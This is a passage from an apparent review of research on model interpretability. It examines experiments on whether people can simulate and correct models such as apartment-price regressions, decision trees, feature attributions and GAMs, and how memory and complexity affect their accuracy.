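In the third experiment, however, people who could see the weights corrected the model's predictions for the unusual apartments about as well as everyone else (p = 0.34 for the two-bathroom apartment and p = 0.85 for the three-bathroom one). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference from the earlier results, and both could be true.

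One possible explanation is information overload, which the paper also suggests as the reason people simulated the transparent eight-feature model so badly. Here it would mean that people looking at the weights never notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. But in the third experiment, participants priced each apartment before they saw the model, so they had already looked at the apartment's features without distraction.

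The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When participants in the first two experiments gave their final estimate, their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. In the third experiment, they saw their own earlier estimate of the price instead. Someone who correctly works out that the model will predict $1.5 million has a high number in front of them, while someone using a black-box model may guess lower. The researchers report that the black-box groups seem to have wrongly assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout. Their guesses of its prediction were therefore too low, but happened to be closer to a sensible price.

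If anchoring is the cause, simulating the model accurately itself makes people worse at catching its errors, at least when they have to write down their simulated prediction first. Overload would affect anyone looking at a crowded screen, however accurately they simulate the model.

There are two reasons to doubt that information overload explains the harm from transparency. The smaller model has only two weights and a constant, which is little to take in. And if the amount of detail were the problem, transparency should have hurt more with eight weights than with two, but there was no significant difference of that kind in either of the first two experiments (p = 0.07 and 0.13).

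A third possibility is that the weights persuaded people. Before the first experiment, the researchers suggested that people who understand a model better may follow it more closely. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason for the high price, and may accept a figure they would have questioned from a black box.

### Testing a warning

The fourth experiment removed the simulation step, so that nobody could anchor on a simulated value, and tested a warning about unusual apartments. The researchers recruited 800 new people and gave them all a two-feature model, but only half could see its weights. Within each half, some participants saw a red warning above the unusual apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and a request below to take this into account.

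Participants practised on five apartments and then priced eight. The last three were the three-bathroom apartment used earlier, an ordinary apartment, and a new invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The two strange apartments appeared in random order, with the ordinary one always between them. For each apartment, participants saw the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. The researchers kept the sign of the difference between the estimate and the prediction, so raising an inflated price no longer counted as a correction.

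| | 726 sq ft | 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, rounded | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Transparent, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Transparent, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less, taking about $70,000 off its price for each apartment, while people with the black box took off about $180,000 (p < 0.001 for both). With the warning, people corrected more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

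### How far the warning supports the overload account

The fourth experiment gives good evidence that the effect does not require anchoring on a simulated value. Participants did not simulate the model's predictions, yet the gap between the transparent and black-box groups on the 726-square-foot apartment was $110,000, close to the $125,000 gap in the first experiment. Participants may still have anchored on the model's prediction, but they all saw the same one. Anchoring on one's own guess could have added to the effect in the first two experiments, but the similar size of the gaps suggests that it did not add much.

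The evidence for overload is weaker. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that the warning helped people notice details they had missed because the weights took up their attention. But the experimenters also used the warning to ask people to act on those details, which would help anyone who had missed the problem for any reason. Someone who had seen the three bathrooms and trusted the weights anyway would also reconsider after reading a warning in red. The experiment shows that people with a transparent model can correct it when told where to look, but not why they hadn't done so unprompted.

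The researchers also did not measure overload. They did not track where participants looked, ask them afterwards how many bathrooms an apartment had, or ask whether they found the screen crowded. Any of these would help separate people who never noticed the odd layout from those who noticed it and still accepted the model's price.

The evidence that the effect disappeared is also stronger for the 726-square-foot apartment, where the gap shrank from $110,000 to nothing, a change of about 2.6 standard errors. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap shrank from $110,000 to $50,000, a change of about 1.4 standard errors that could well be chance. A gap that is significant without the warning but not with it does not prove that the warning removed it.

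Even the people who saw the warning probably corrected too little. Their average estimates for the smaller apartment work out to $2,400 to $2,540 per square foot, while the highest price among the real apartments was $1,650 per square foot. At that rate, the smaller apartment would cost about $580,000. The warning brought people with a transparent model roughly level with the others, but all of them still gave estimates close to an unrealistic price.

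### Limits and suggested designs

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested lay people with one type of model in one domain, and they acknowledge that data scientists, estate agents or doctors might behave differently. The sessions were too short for participants to learn where the model fails. They also note that a two-feature model may have seemed too simple to people who could see six more features, and that telling participants the other six would not improve its accuracy might have changed how they used the model.

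The study also tested only one kind of error, in which the model overpriced an apartment with too many bathrooms. The results may not carry over to a model that undervalues something, or to one with a wrong weight that slightly affects every prediction. Someone looking at the formula might spot a wrong weight faster than someone who sees only prices.

The researchers had used the weights this way themselves to invent an apartment that would fool the model, because they could see how much a bathroom added to its predicted price. They also note that some kinds of debugging require access to a model's workings. But they were looking for a failure, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Transparency may help people audit a model but hinder those who are using it, though no experiment here compared the two.

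They suggest three changes to the way software presents models to people:

- Warn people when an input is unusual, perhaps with a second model trained to detect such cases.
- Ask people for their own estimate before they see the model or its prediction.
- Hide the model's workings until someone asks to see them.

The third experiment supports the idea of asking first, because transparency did no harm there. But it differed from the first two in other ways, including a shorter practice phase and no simulation, so it does not isolate the effect of asking first. The warnings in the fourth experiment appeared only on apartments that really were strange. A trained detector would sometimes flag an ordinary apartment or miss an odd one, and people might learn to ignore it. The researchers present all three suggestions as ideas to test.

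### Measuring simulation and decisions together

Other researchers have also questioned whether predicting a model's output is the right test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few studies measure whether explanations help people predict the true answer rather than the model's answer. To anticipate a mistake, a person needs an idea of both, and simulation tests only whether they can predict the model's answer.

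In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a model's output using explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. Average accuracy fell from 69 percent with fully correct explanations to 54 percent with those that were 70 percent correct and 53 percent with those that were 55 percent correct. Even with fully correct explanations, some participants did very well while others stayed close to guessing. Simulation scores therefore reflect errors in the explanation but not errors in the model, because an accurate explanation of a bad model lets people predict its bad outputs. The apartment weights, for example, were a complete and correct account of why the model overpriced bathrooms.

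The choice of task can reverse which of two explanations people trust and prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) compares proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's decision, with actual decisions that people make with the AI's help. Participants trusted and preferred inductive explanations, which give examples, in the proxy task, but deductive explanations, which give rules, when making actual decisions. The paper attributes the reversal to proxy tasks shifting people's attention to the AI and away from the decision. This fits the apartment results, where people who focused on how the model worked were less likely to correct its price for an unusual apartment. However, the 2020 paper's reversal was in trust and preference, so it does not show which explanation led to better decisions.

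The same paper also gives a reason to be careful about having people think aloud while they use a model, one of the follow-ups that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose. In an in-person study, people who thought aloud during the actual decision task gave responses that resembled those from the proxy task. Talking through a decision may lead people to pay more attention to the AI than they normally would, which could hide the inattention that the researchers want to study.

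*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* pairs simulation with a task closer to catching a fault, in which people decide whether the AI relied on a forbidden feature. A compliance officer, for example, might check that a lender does not use an applicant's race. In a linear model this takes no arithmetic, because the person only has to check whether that feature has a weight. Shortening the explanation to the three largest terms would make the score easier to simulate, but it could remove the term for race. An explanation can therefore be good for simulation and bad for finding this kind of fault, even if the person reads it carefully.

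Some recent experiments study what people do with a model's prediction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predict bike rentals with or without seeing the model's structure. Some must accept the model's prediction exactly or ignore it, some can change it by up to 50 bikes, and some can change it freely. This matters for catching errors because people who can only accept or reject a prediction cannot make partial corrections like the ones people made to the apartment prices. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports the error in people's own house-price estimates, separately for cases where they followed the AI and cases where they did not. In some trials the researchers hid three of each house's ten features, which makes it harder for people to notice what is odd about the house.

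The data from the apartment experiments allow a closer test. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment and then gave their own, but the published analysis compares groups, not individuals. If anchoring occurs, the people in each group who guessed the model's price most accurately should have corrected it least. If understanding the model helps, they should have corrected it most. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have made their data and code public, so other researchers could check this without recruiting new participants. A correlation would not show that simulating the model well affects correction, because people who are good at arithmetic may also know more about apartments. To test for an effect, an experimenter would have to teach some participants to simulate a model well, leave others untrained, and give both groups the same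 faulty predictions.

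## Whether people read the explanation or remember it

In most of the experiments so far, the model or explanation stayed on the screen while people predicted the output. Outside experiments, people often have to rely on memory. A loan officer might study a lender's formula during training and then anticipate its decisions for months without seeing it again. According to cognitive load theory, a long formula should then be much harder to use than a short one.

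*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) includes a strong version of this idea as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis is that people who study a machine-learned theory too complex for them to recall in full will do worse afterwards than people who learned on their own.

Testing these ideas requires comparing people's accuracy while they can see the explanation with their accuracy after it is removed. It also requires comparing people who have studied an explanation with people who never had one.

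### Rules and weights, in view and out of sight

Rawshan and colleagues ran the first comparison on 340 people recruited through Prolific. Another 300 failed a comprehension check and did not take part. Participants predicted how a small neural network would sort wines into high and low quality, or mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The researchers renamed the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not use what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

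Each wine or mushroom had six features. One group of participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network, another saw the weights of a linear model that did the same, and a third saw one of the two at random on each trial. Everyone first did 40 forward simulations, with the explanation shown on only some of them, and learned the network's answer after each one. Participants then did 40 counterfactual simulations, in which they changed one feature just enough to flip the network's answer, and received no feedback.

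The researchers chose cases where the explanation matched the network's output 90 percent of the time, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Forward simulation | Explanation in view | Explanation out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Tree, wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Weights, mushrooms | 65.6% | Not significantly different |
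| Weights, wine | Not significantly different | 72.3% |

People with the tree lost 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine when they could no longer see it (p < 0.001 for both). People with the weights, or with a mixture of the two, did about as well after the explanation was hidden. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people absorb weights more easily.

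If taking an explanation away makes no difference, people may have learned it, or they may never have used it much. The second seems likely for the weights in the mushroom task, where people who could see them were right 13 percentage points less often than people who could see the tree. The wine result is better evidence of learning. When people could see only the wine's features, those who had studied the weights were right 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent for those who had studied the tree. Slack and colleagues found that trees were the easiest type of model to simulate, but their participants could always see the tree.

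### Why a tree is harder to remember

To follow a tree from memory, a person needs to remember each question, its cut-off and which branch to take, and forgetting any one of these can leave them unable to continue. In think-aloud sessions before the main experiment, one student compared a value with 0.56 when the cut-off was 0.72, and another sometimes could not remember which feature came next. Weights are easier to use when only partly remembered, because someone who has forgotten every number may still know that alcohol pushes a wine towards Type 2 and that this wine has a lot of it.

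The researchers' computer model of a person, which they call CoXAM, suggests a second reason. It gives each remembered item an activation, which rises each time the person uses the item and fades as time passes:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + ...)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use. (The full formula also includes random noise and a penalty for items that match the person's search poorly.) The person recalls the item only if its activation is above a threshold.

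Suppose a new wine comes up every 20 seconds. Someone who adds up all the weights has used the weight for alcohol 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds ago, which gives an activation of ln(0.62), or about −0.5. If only one of the last four wines reached a question near the bottom of a tree, 80 seconds ago, that question's activation is ln(0.11), or about −2.2, so the person is much more likely to have forgotten it. People using a linear model practice every weight on every case, while people using a tree practice only the questions on one path, so they use each part of the tree less often as it gets bigger.

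On this account, size should matter more when people remember an explanation than when they read it. A full tree of depth three has seven questions to remember, compared with three for a tree of depth two, but a person reading it answers only one more. Rawshan and colleagues gave some people trees of depth two or linear models with three weights, and others trees of depth three or linear models with six. They found no significant effect of size, either alone or in interaction with other conditions, and left it out of the rest of their analysis. This is the most direct evidence on whether size matters more when people rely on memory, and it does not support the idea. However, the 340 participants were spread over 12 combinations of explanation, size and dataset, about 28 in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The range of sizes was also small.

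Tree size also varied in a way the researchers did not control. The mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, and the mushroom data were more nonlinear, meaning that the answer depended less on a simple weighted sum. The researchers mention both as likely reasons why the tree beat the weights on mushrooms. Because both differences occurred together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

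The tutorials may have contributed to the difference in recall. People with the weights read a tip to focus on the features that usually contribute most and to notice whether their values were very high or very low, which they could do without remembering any numbers. People with the tree read that they did not need to copy it down because they would see it again. An experiment on recall would ideally give both groups the same encouragement to memorize.

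### Changing the answer

Counterfactual simulation was harder than forward simulation with every kind of explanation. On wine, people with the weights flipped the network's answer 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for people with the tree (p < 0.001). On mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

People with the tree made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the cut-offs and moved a value just past one. That is enough to change the tree's answer, but the network's own boundary may lie further away. The virtual participants built with CoXAM had this problem. On the wine data, those that moved a value across a cut-off changed the tree's answer 61 percent of the time but the network's only 33 percent. Real people may differ, because CoXAM matched them less closely on this task (a correlation of 0.72 across conditions) than on forward simulation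 (0.91).

The experiment provides little evidence about how memory affects counterfactual simulation, because everyone did the 40 forward simulations first and had probably learned whatever they were going to learn by then. The researchers report that memory limits made no difference to counterfactual simulation with the tasks in this order.

### Scores that change with every case

Everyone in that experiment saw an explanation at some point. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the same three researchers, included a group that never saw one, which allows the second comparison. The researchers recruited 335 people through Prolific, after turning away 165 who failed a comprehension check. Participants predicted a model's yes-or-no answers about wine quality, the type of forest on a piece of land, or a person's income. Each case had five features.

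Some participants saw feature attributions (signed scores), drawn as red bars for one label and blue bars for the other. Others saw importance scores, which showed how much a feature mattered but not in which direction. The rest saw only the features. Each person completed two sessions, each with ten practice cases with feedback followed by 36 test cases without feedback. The explanation was visible for half of the test cases.

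| Correct forward simulations | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, in view | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Signed scores, out of sight | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance scores, in view | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Importance scores, out of sight | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never had an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People who could see the signed scores did best on all three datasets. They could more or less read off the answer by checking whether the blue bars outweighed the red ones. On the forest cases, their accuracy fell from 95 to 57 percent without the bars, which is no better than that of people who had never seen an explanation. They had used the bars without learning much about how the model behaved.

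Losing signed scores differs from forgetting a weight or a cut-off. A person can learn a weight once and reuse it because it applies to every case, but the signed scores are different for each wine. When the scores are no longer shown, a person has to guess them from the cases they have already seen.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had trained with either type of explanation significantly outperformed those who never had one, even when tested without it. Their tables support this less firmly, since accuracy was higher in five of the six comparisons but the difference was statistically significant in only one, for importance scores on wine. There is also no sign that studying an explanation did harm. The only group to score below the people without explanations did so by 1.4 points, on the forest cases, which is well within chance. This is a weak test of the 2020 hypothesis,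 though, because five bars are not too complex to recall.

### Attending to a few features

The researchers had already watched 20 students do the task while thinking aloud, and had seen four ways of going about it:

- **A few favourite features.** The student decided which features mattered in general, compared the new case with remembered cases on those, and ignored the rest.
- **The important features in this case.** The student looked at the features with the highest importance scores and recalled cases with similar values.
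- **Adding up.** The student weighed the scores on one side against those on the other, often using only the longest bars. If the scores had no sign, they guessed the direction from earlier cases.
- **Patterns in the scores.** The student looked only at the importance scores, for instance whether one feature scored higher than another, and ignored the features' values.

The last method is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. The first method needs no explanation, and some students returned to it after giving up on their explanation. Although the students had only five features to consider, most concentrated on fewer.

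In the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred how participants reached their answers by turning each method into a formula, fitting the formulas to each person's answers in a session, and keeping the one that matched best. When participants could see signed scores, everyone whose answers did not look random matched the adding-up method. Without those scores, 32 to 65 percent still matched it, depending on the dataset, and the rest went back to a few favourite features. When participants could see importance scores, 22 to 35 percent matched the favourite-features method, which doesn't use the scores. About 14 percent of participants matched random guessing best.

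According to these fits, people used between 2.3 and 3.8 features on average, depending on the method. These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers limited the fitted number to between one and four, so they could not have identified anyone who used all five features. For two of the methods, the spread they report around the average is also larger than is possible for numbers between one and four.

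### How the memory model works

The formulas for the methods that depend on memory share one account of remembering, which comes from research on learning by example. A person stores each case along with its answer, and judges a new case by the stored ones that resemble it. There are four steps:

1. **Fading.** Each stored case has an activation A = −0.5 × ln(t), where t is the time since the person saw it. If A falls below a threshold, the person has forgotten the case. The threshold differs from person to person.
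2. **Distance.** The distance d between the new case and a stored one is the average squared difference between their values, over the features that the person attends to.
3. **Similarity.** The two combine into S = exp(−αd + A), where α says how quickly a resemblance loses its force as the distance grows.
4. **Choice.** The probability of choosing Type 2 is the total similarity of the stored Type 2 cases divided by the total similarity of all the stored cases that the person remembers.

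Take a person who attends to alcohol and sulphates, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a new wine with values of 0.8 and 0.6. Set α at 25 and the threshold at −2.6, which are close to the averages that the researchers fitted, and measure time in seconds. The person has seen three wines:

| Stored wine | Alcohol, sulphates | Seen | Activation | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | 0.7, 0.6 | 25 seconds ago | −1.6 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
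| Type 1 | 0.5, 0.4 | 16 seconds ago | −1.4 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| Type 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 400 seconds ago | −3.0 | 0 | Forgotten |

The probability that the person says Type 2 is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.05), or 78 percent. The third wine is identical to the new one and was Type 1, but its activation is below the threshold, so it doesn't affect the prediction. If the person had remembered it, its similarity would have been 0.05 and the probability would have dropped to 64 percent. With this threshold, a person remembers a stored case for about three minutes.

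The distance excludes features that the person ignores. If the network relied heavily on pH, someone who ignored it would make systematic mistakes, however good their memory was.

The model skips these steps when the signed scores are on the screen. It adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability, so a large total in favour of Type 2 makes that answer nearly certain. When the scores have no sign or are not visible, the model has to estimate each feature's direction from stored cases with similar values, which brings back memory errors.

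### Virtual people with one to nine features

Once the formulas reproduced real participants' answers reasonably well, Bin Rawshan and colleagues used them to simulate experiments that would have been expensive to run with people. In one, they varied the number of features from one to nine and generated 100 virtual participants for each condition. The virtual participants went through the same training and testing as the real ones, using cases from the wine and forest data.

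Without an explanation, people's accuracy fell as the number of features rose. Importance scores made this drop smaller. When people could see signed scores, their accuracy rose as features were added.

If real people behaved in the same way, this would resolve much of the disagreement about size. More parts would make simulation harder for people who have to remember how a model behaves, but not for people who can read off signed scores. However, no real person in the study saw a case with one feature or with nine. The researchers describe the results as hypotheses that studies with people must still test.

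One reason to be careful with the prediction is that the formulas are based on people who all saw five features. The virtual participants also used the same mix of methods whether they had one feature or nine, whereas real people would probably change their approach as the number of features grew. The better accuracy with signed scores comes partly from the model's design, because it adds up visible scores without drawing on memory, while real people may lose track when there are nine bars.

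The researchers suggest that information overload may explain the fall in performance without explanations, but their memory formulas don't represent overload. A stored case fades at the same rate whether it has two features or nine. More likely, the virtual participants picked the wrong features more often when there were nine, because they attended to at most four and had only ten practice cases to learn which ones mattered.

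The virtual participants also reproduced the pattern of real people's results better than the exact numbers. Across conditions, the accuracy of virtual and real participants was correlated at 0.99. On the income data, however, virtual participants who never saw an explanation were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for real ones.

The prediction about signed scores seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, where people were much worse at simulating a model with eight visible weights than one with two. But apartment participants had to multiply each weight by a value before adding, and they had to name a price. In the virtual experiment, the multiplication was already done, and only the side with the larger total mattered. Both results could hold, and an experiment that showed real people weights or signed scores for two, five and nine features would test whether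 they do.

Another virtual experiment varied the number of practice cases from one to 13. Without an explanation, accuracy improved with more practice and then levelled off. When signed scores were visible, more practice made no difference because there was nothing left to learn.

### Charts with fewer bends

Researchers have also tried to reduce the effort an explanation takes without simply deleting parts of it. Brian Lim, who co-wrote both studies above, worked on two such methods, so much of this evidence comes from one research group.

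The first method deals with reading. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one contribution per feature, as a linear model does, but each contribution follows a curve instead of a straight line. People see the curves as line charts. In the loan score, every thousand dollars of income added 4 points, so people had one number to learn. A GAM might add 4 points per thousand up to 50,000 dollars, 2 points per thousand from there to 80,000 and nothing after that. An applicant who earns 60,000 dollars would then get (4 × 50) + (2 × 10) = 220 points from income. To work out the points for any income, a person would have to learn three slopes and two turning points.

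In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise between a short linear model and a full generalized additive model (GAM). According to a later paper by Bo and colleagues, the method estimates the cognitive load of a line chart by counting its visual chunks, then shows plain weights for some features and charts with fewer bends for others. In Abdul and colleagues' overview, the linear model has the lowest load and the lowest accuracy, and the full GAM has the highest of both. They place their method's load between the two and rate its accuracy as high as the GAM's.

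Accuracy here means how well the model predicts, not how well people simulate it. The method gives up detail in the curves and some of the simplicity of a list of weights. In *Human-centred explainable AI*, an NUS Computing article about the work, Lim describes the problem as a choice between bar charts that are easy to understand but lack detail and accurate line charts that are "overly tedious for people to read".

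Counting bends is only one way to estimate load. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2025) looks at several visual properties of such charts, including the number of kinks, meaning peaks and dips. The income curve above has two bends to remember but no kinks, because it never turns downwards. How two charts rank can therefore depend on which feature a researcher counts.

### Learning a model in stages

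In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) focus on what people remember. They object that methods such as COGAM improve one explanation at a time and overlook people's ability to build up knowledge. They compare this to physics, where students learn Newton's mechanics first and relativity later, as a correction for very fast objects.

They applied this to a model's predicted prices for houses in King County, in the United States, based on four features: bathrooms, living area, grade and age. A short list of weights covers ordinary houses, and a second column shows how much to add to each weight for houses with at least 2,500 square feet of living area. Every thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the predicted price of an ordinary house, and $120,000 more than that to the price of a large one. So the living area of a 1,500-square-foot house contributes 1.5 × $95,000 = $142,500, and that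 of a 3,000-square-foot house contributes 3 × ($95,000 + $120,000) = $645,000. Someone who already knows the weight for living area in ordinary houses needs only one more number to work out its contribution in large ones.

To keep the second column short, the researchers trained the explanation with a lasso-style regularizer, which pushes many corrections to zero. A person can skip any feature whose correction is zero.

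They compared this with three alternatives: one list of weights for all houses, two unrelated lists for ordinary and large houses, and a separate list for each house. With four features and a constant, the first has five numbers and the second has ten, while the staged version has somewhere from five to ten. The table shows how far each explanation's price was from the price that the model predicted, on average:

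| Explanation | All houses | Ordinary houses | Large houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | $68,400 | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Two unrelated lists | $48,500 | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| One list plus corrections | $53,800 | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| A list for each house | $32,400 | $26,900 | $47,000 |

The staged version was about $5,000 less precise than two unrelated lists, but it had fewer numbers to learn. It still achieved almost three-quarters of the improvement that the two lists offered over one. When the researchers repeated the comparison on data about heart disease and the fuel efficiency of cars, the loss of precision was negligible. The lists for individual houses were the most precise, but a person who learns one has learned only about that house and others like it, which is also the drawback of the signed scores.

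These errors were calculated without human participants, but they limit how well people could do. Someone who remembered the staged list perfectly and did the arithmetic correctly would still miss the model's price by $53,800 on average. In the apartment experiments, the weights were the model itself, so a perfect calculation would have given the model's exact price before rounding. A staged explanation that people remember better therefore helps them predict the price only if better memory reduces their error by more than the explanation adds.

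Bo and colleagues also interviewed 14 students while they used the explanations to predict the model's prices. Everyone began with the single list and then tried one to three of the other versions, with three houses for each. Most preferred explanations that changed with the house. One said "it's not very realistic for the factors to be the same" for different types of house, although another found fixed weights more intuitive. The students thought the staged version was more memorable and more accurate than two unrelated lists, but the researchers calculated that it was slightly less accurate. The students also judged how memorable it was while they could still see it. The interviewers helped them throughout, so the researchers report no accuracy scores from these sessions.

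## Whether the results agree across models, tasks and measures

A developer who wants an understandable model would like one measure of complexity to penalize, whatever the model or task. Experimenters have instead counted features, operations, leaves, lines and chunks, and two further studies add to the list. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used people's response times to guide the choice among hundreds of decision trees. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many visual concepts people can handle in an explanation of a photograph. The table lists both with the main experiments on simulation. Isaac Lage led two of the studies, so the table labels them "decision sets" and "trees".

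| Experiment | What varied | Range | Task | Measure | Effect of more complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Features with visible weights | 2, 8 | Forward simulation of a price | Simulation error | Error doubled |
| Slack and colleagues | Operations in three types of model | Up to more than 100 | Forward and counterfactual simulation, yes or no | Time, accuracy | Time rose; accuracy fell clearly only for trees |
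| Piltaver and colleagues | Question depth, leaves | 3 to 11 leaves | Forward simulation and three other tasks | Time, accuracy | Time rose; accuracy barely changed |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Lines, chunks, repetition | 2 to 10 lines | Verification | Time, accuracy | Time rose; accuracy fell with length in one domain |
| Lage and colleagues, decision sets | Lines, output terms, chunks, repetition | 2 to 10 lines, 1 to 5 chunks | Forward simulation, verification, counterfactual | Time, accuracy | Time rose; no significant change in accuracy |
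| Rawshan and colleagues | Tree depth or number of weights | Depth 2 or 3; 3 or 6 weights | Forward and counterfactual simulation | Accuracy | No significant effect |
| Lage and colleagues, trees | Nodes, features, path length | Depth of at most 7 | Forward simulation | Time | Time was lower for simpler trees, but not significantly |
| *A Sim2Real Approach* | Sparse or fuller lists of scores | Four kinds of explanation | Forward and counterfactual simulation, finding a forbidden feature | Accuracy | Depended on the task |
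| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Visual concepts | 8, 16, 32 | Spotting concepts, forward simulation | Time, recall, accuracy | Time rose; recall fell; accuracy was flat |

### Time rises, accuracy sometimes falls

In most of the results, people took longer when the model or explanation had more operations, questions, lines or concepts to work through. The effect on accuracy differed between studies. Error doubled in the apartment experiment, accuracy fell for trees in the operation-count study, and in the other studies accuracy changed little or changed in only one domain.

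Much of this disagreement could come from the way researchers ran the experiments. The loan score with two features takes four arithmetic steps and the one with eight takes sixteen. Suppose that half of the participants are careful and make a mistake at 2 percent of steps, while the other half make one at 10 percent. Suppose also that a person who makes a mistake ends up on the right side of the cut-off half the time. The same people doing the same sums would then produce four different results, depending on who stays in the analysis and what counts as correct:

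| Correct answers in this invented example | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, must give the exact score | 79% | 45% |
| Everyone, must answer yes or no | 89% | 73% |
| Careful half only, must give the exact score | 92% | 72% |
| Careful half only, must answer yes or no | 96% | 86% |

The cost of six extra features shrinks from 34 percentage points to 10, although nothing about the model has changed.

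The experiments differ in whom they included and how they scored guesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept everyone they had assigned to a model and measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. The decision-set study analysed 367 of 900 people, after excluding those who made mistakes on practice questions. *A Sim2Real Approach* kept 156 of 287, and Rawshan and colleagues turned away almost half of the people who tried to take part. Screening is reasonable when the aim is to study people who understand the task, but it also removes those most likely to struggle with complexity.

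Exclusion cannot be the whole explanation, because Slack and colleagues kept 93 percent of their participants and still found no clear fall in accuracy for logistic regression. Their questions required only a yes or a no, which a person can sometimes get right without finishing the calculation. The worksheet in their printed example has five lines. The first gives −218 × 0.2 = −43.6 and the second gives −220 × −0.09 = 19.8, for a running total of −23.8. Two of the remaining lines lower the total, one adds nothing, and the constant is only 0.02. The answer is no whenever the total is below zero, so a person who stopped after two lines would be right, but would have made a large error if asked for the total itself.

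Participants could also have skipped the hardest step, the formula at the end of the worksheet, and just checked the sign of the total. The formula's result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. The worksheet suggested typing the formula into a search bar, which protected people from mistakes in that step but added to the time the model seemed to require.

Instructions and pay also affect which measure is more useful. The decision-set participants were told that accuracy came first, and they took longer on harder sets. The apartment participants were paid the same however little time they spent. Response time is therefore more sensitive when people try hard, and accuracy or error is more informative when they do not.

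Even the time added by each extra part of an explanation depends on the type of part. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the median time per photograph rose from 17.4 seconds with eight concepts to 46.2 with 32, or about 1.2 seconds for each added concept. That is close to the 1.0 to 1.2 seconds for each added line in the decision sets, but each added chunk in those sets took about six seconds. A complexity penalty that gave every part the same weight would therefore either overweight lines or underweight chunks by a factor of about five.

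### Letting response times choose the model

The usual approach is to guess which measure matters, penalize it during training and hope that the resulting model is easy to use. Lage and colleagues tried to skip the guess in their 2018 study by measuring how long people took to simulate each candidate model. Since every measurement requires a group of people to take a quiz, the method has to find a good model with few quizzes:

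1. Train hundreds of models and keep those that predict well enough. For the two datasets they tested with people, the researchers trained 500 decision trees each. They required an accuracy of 95 percent for trees that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and 80 percent for trees that use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
2. Give people a quiz on one tree and record their average response time.
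3. Use the times so far to predict the times for the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. The method also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. Test the tree with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty, and return to step 3.

The subtraction in the last step makes the method explore. If one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6, their values are 18 and 16. The method tests the second tree because it might be much faster.

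The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven for the census trees and nine for the mushroom trees. They took ten eight-question quizzes, then two more on comparison trees that scored best on standard measures. In each question they saw a tree and the values of the features it used, and gave the tree's prediction. Average response times fell over the ten rounds and ended close to those for the two comparison trees. Accuracy stayed above 85 percent throughout.

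The researchers also tracked four measures of tree size that the method did not use: the number of nodes, the number of features, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. On the mushroom data, the search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On the census data, it ended with the tree that used the fewest features. A developer who had penalized nodes for both datasets, or features for both, would have missed the tree that the search chose using people's times for one of the datasets.

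Computer simulations without participants suggest that using the wrong measure can lead to a poor choice of model. When the researchers treated one of the four measures as the true one and chose the best tree by another, the chosen tree sometimes ranked far down the true order. Choosing by the right measure, computed on a small sample of inputs, could also yield better models than choosing by the wrong measure computed exactly. That supports asking a few people about a few cases, even if their answers are noisy.

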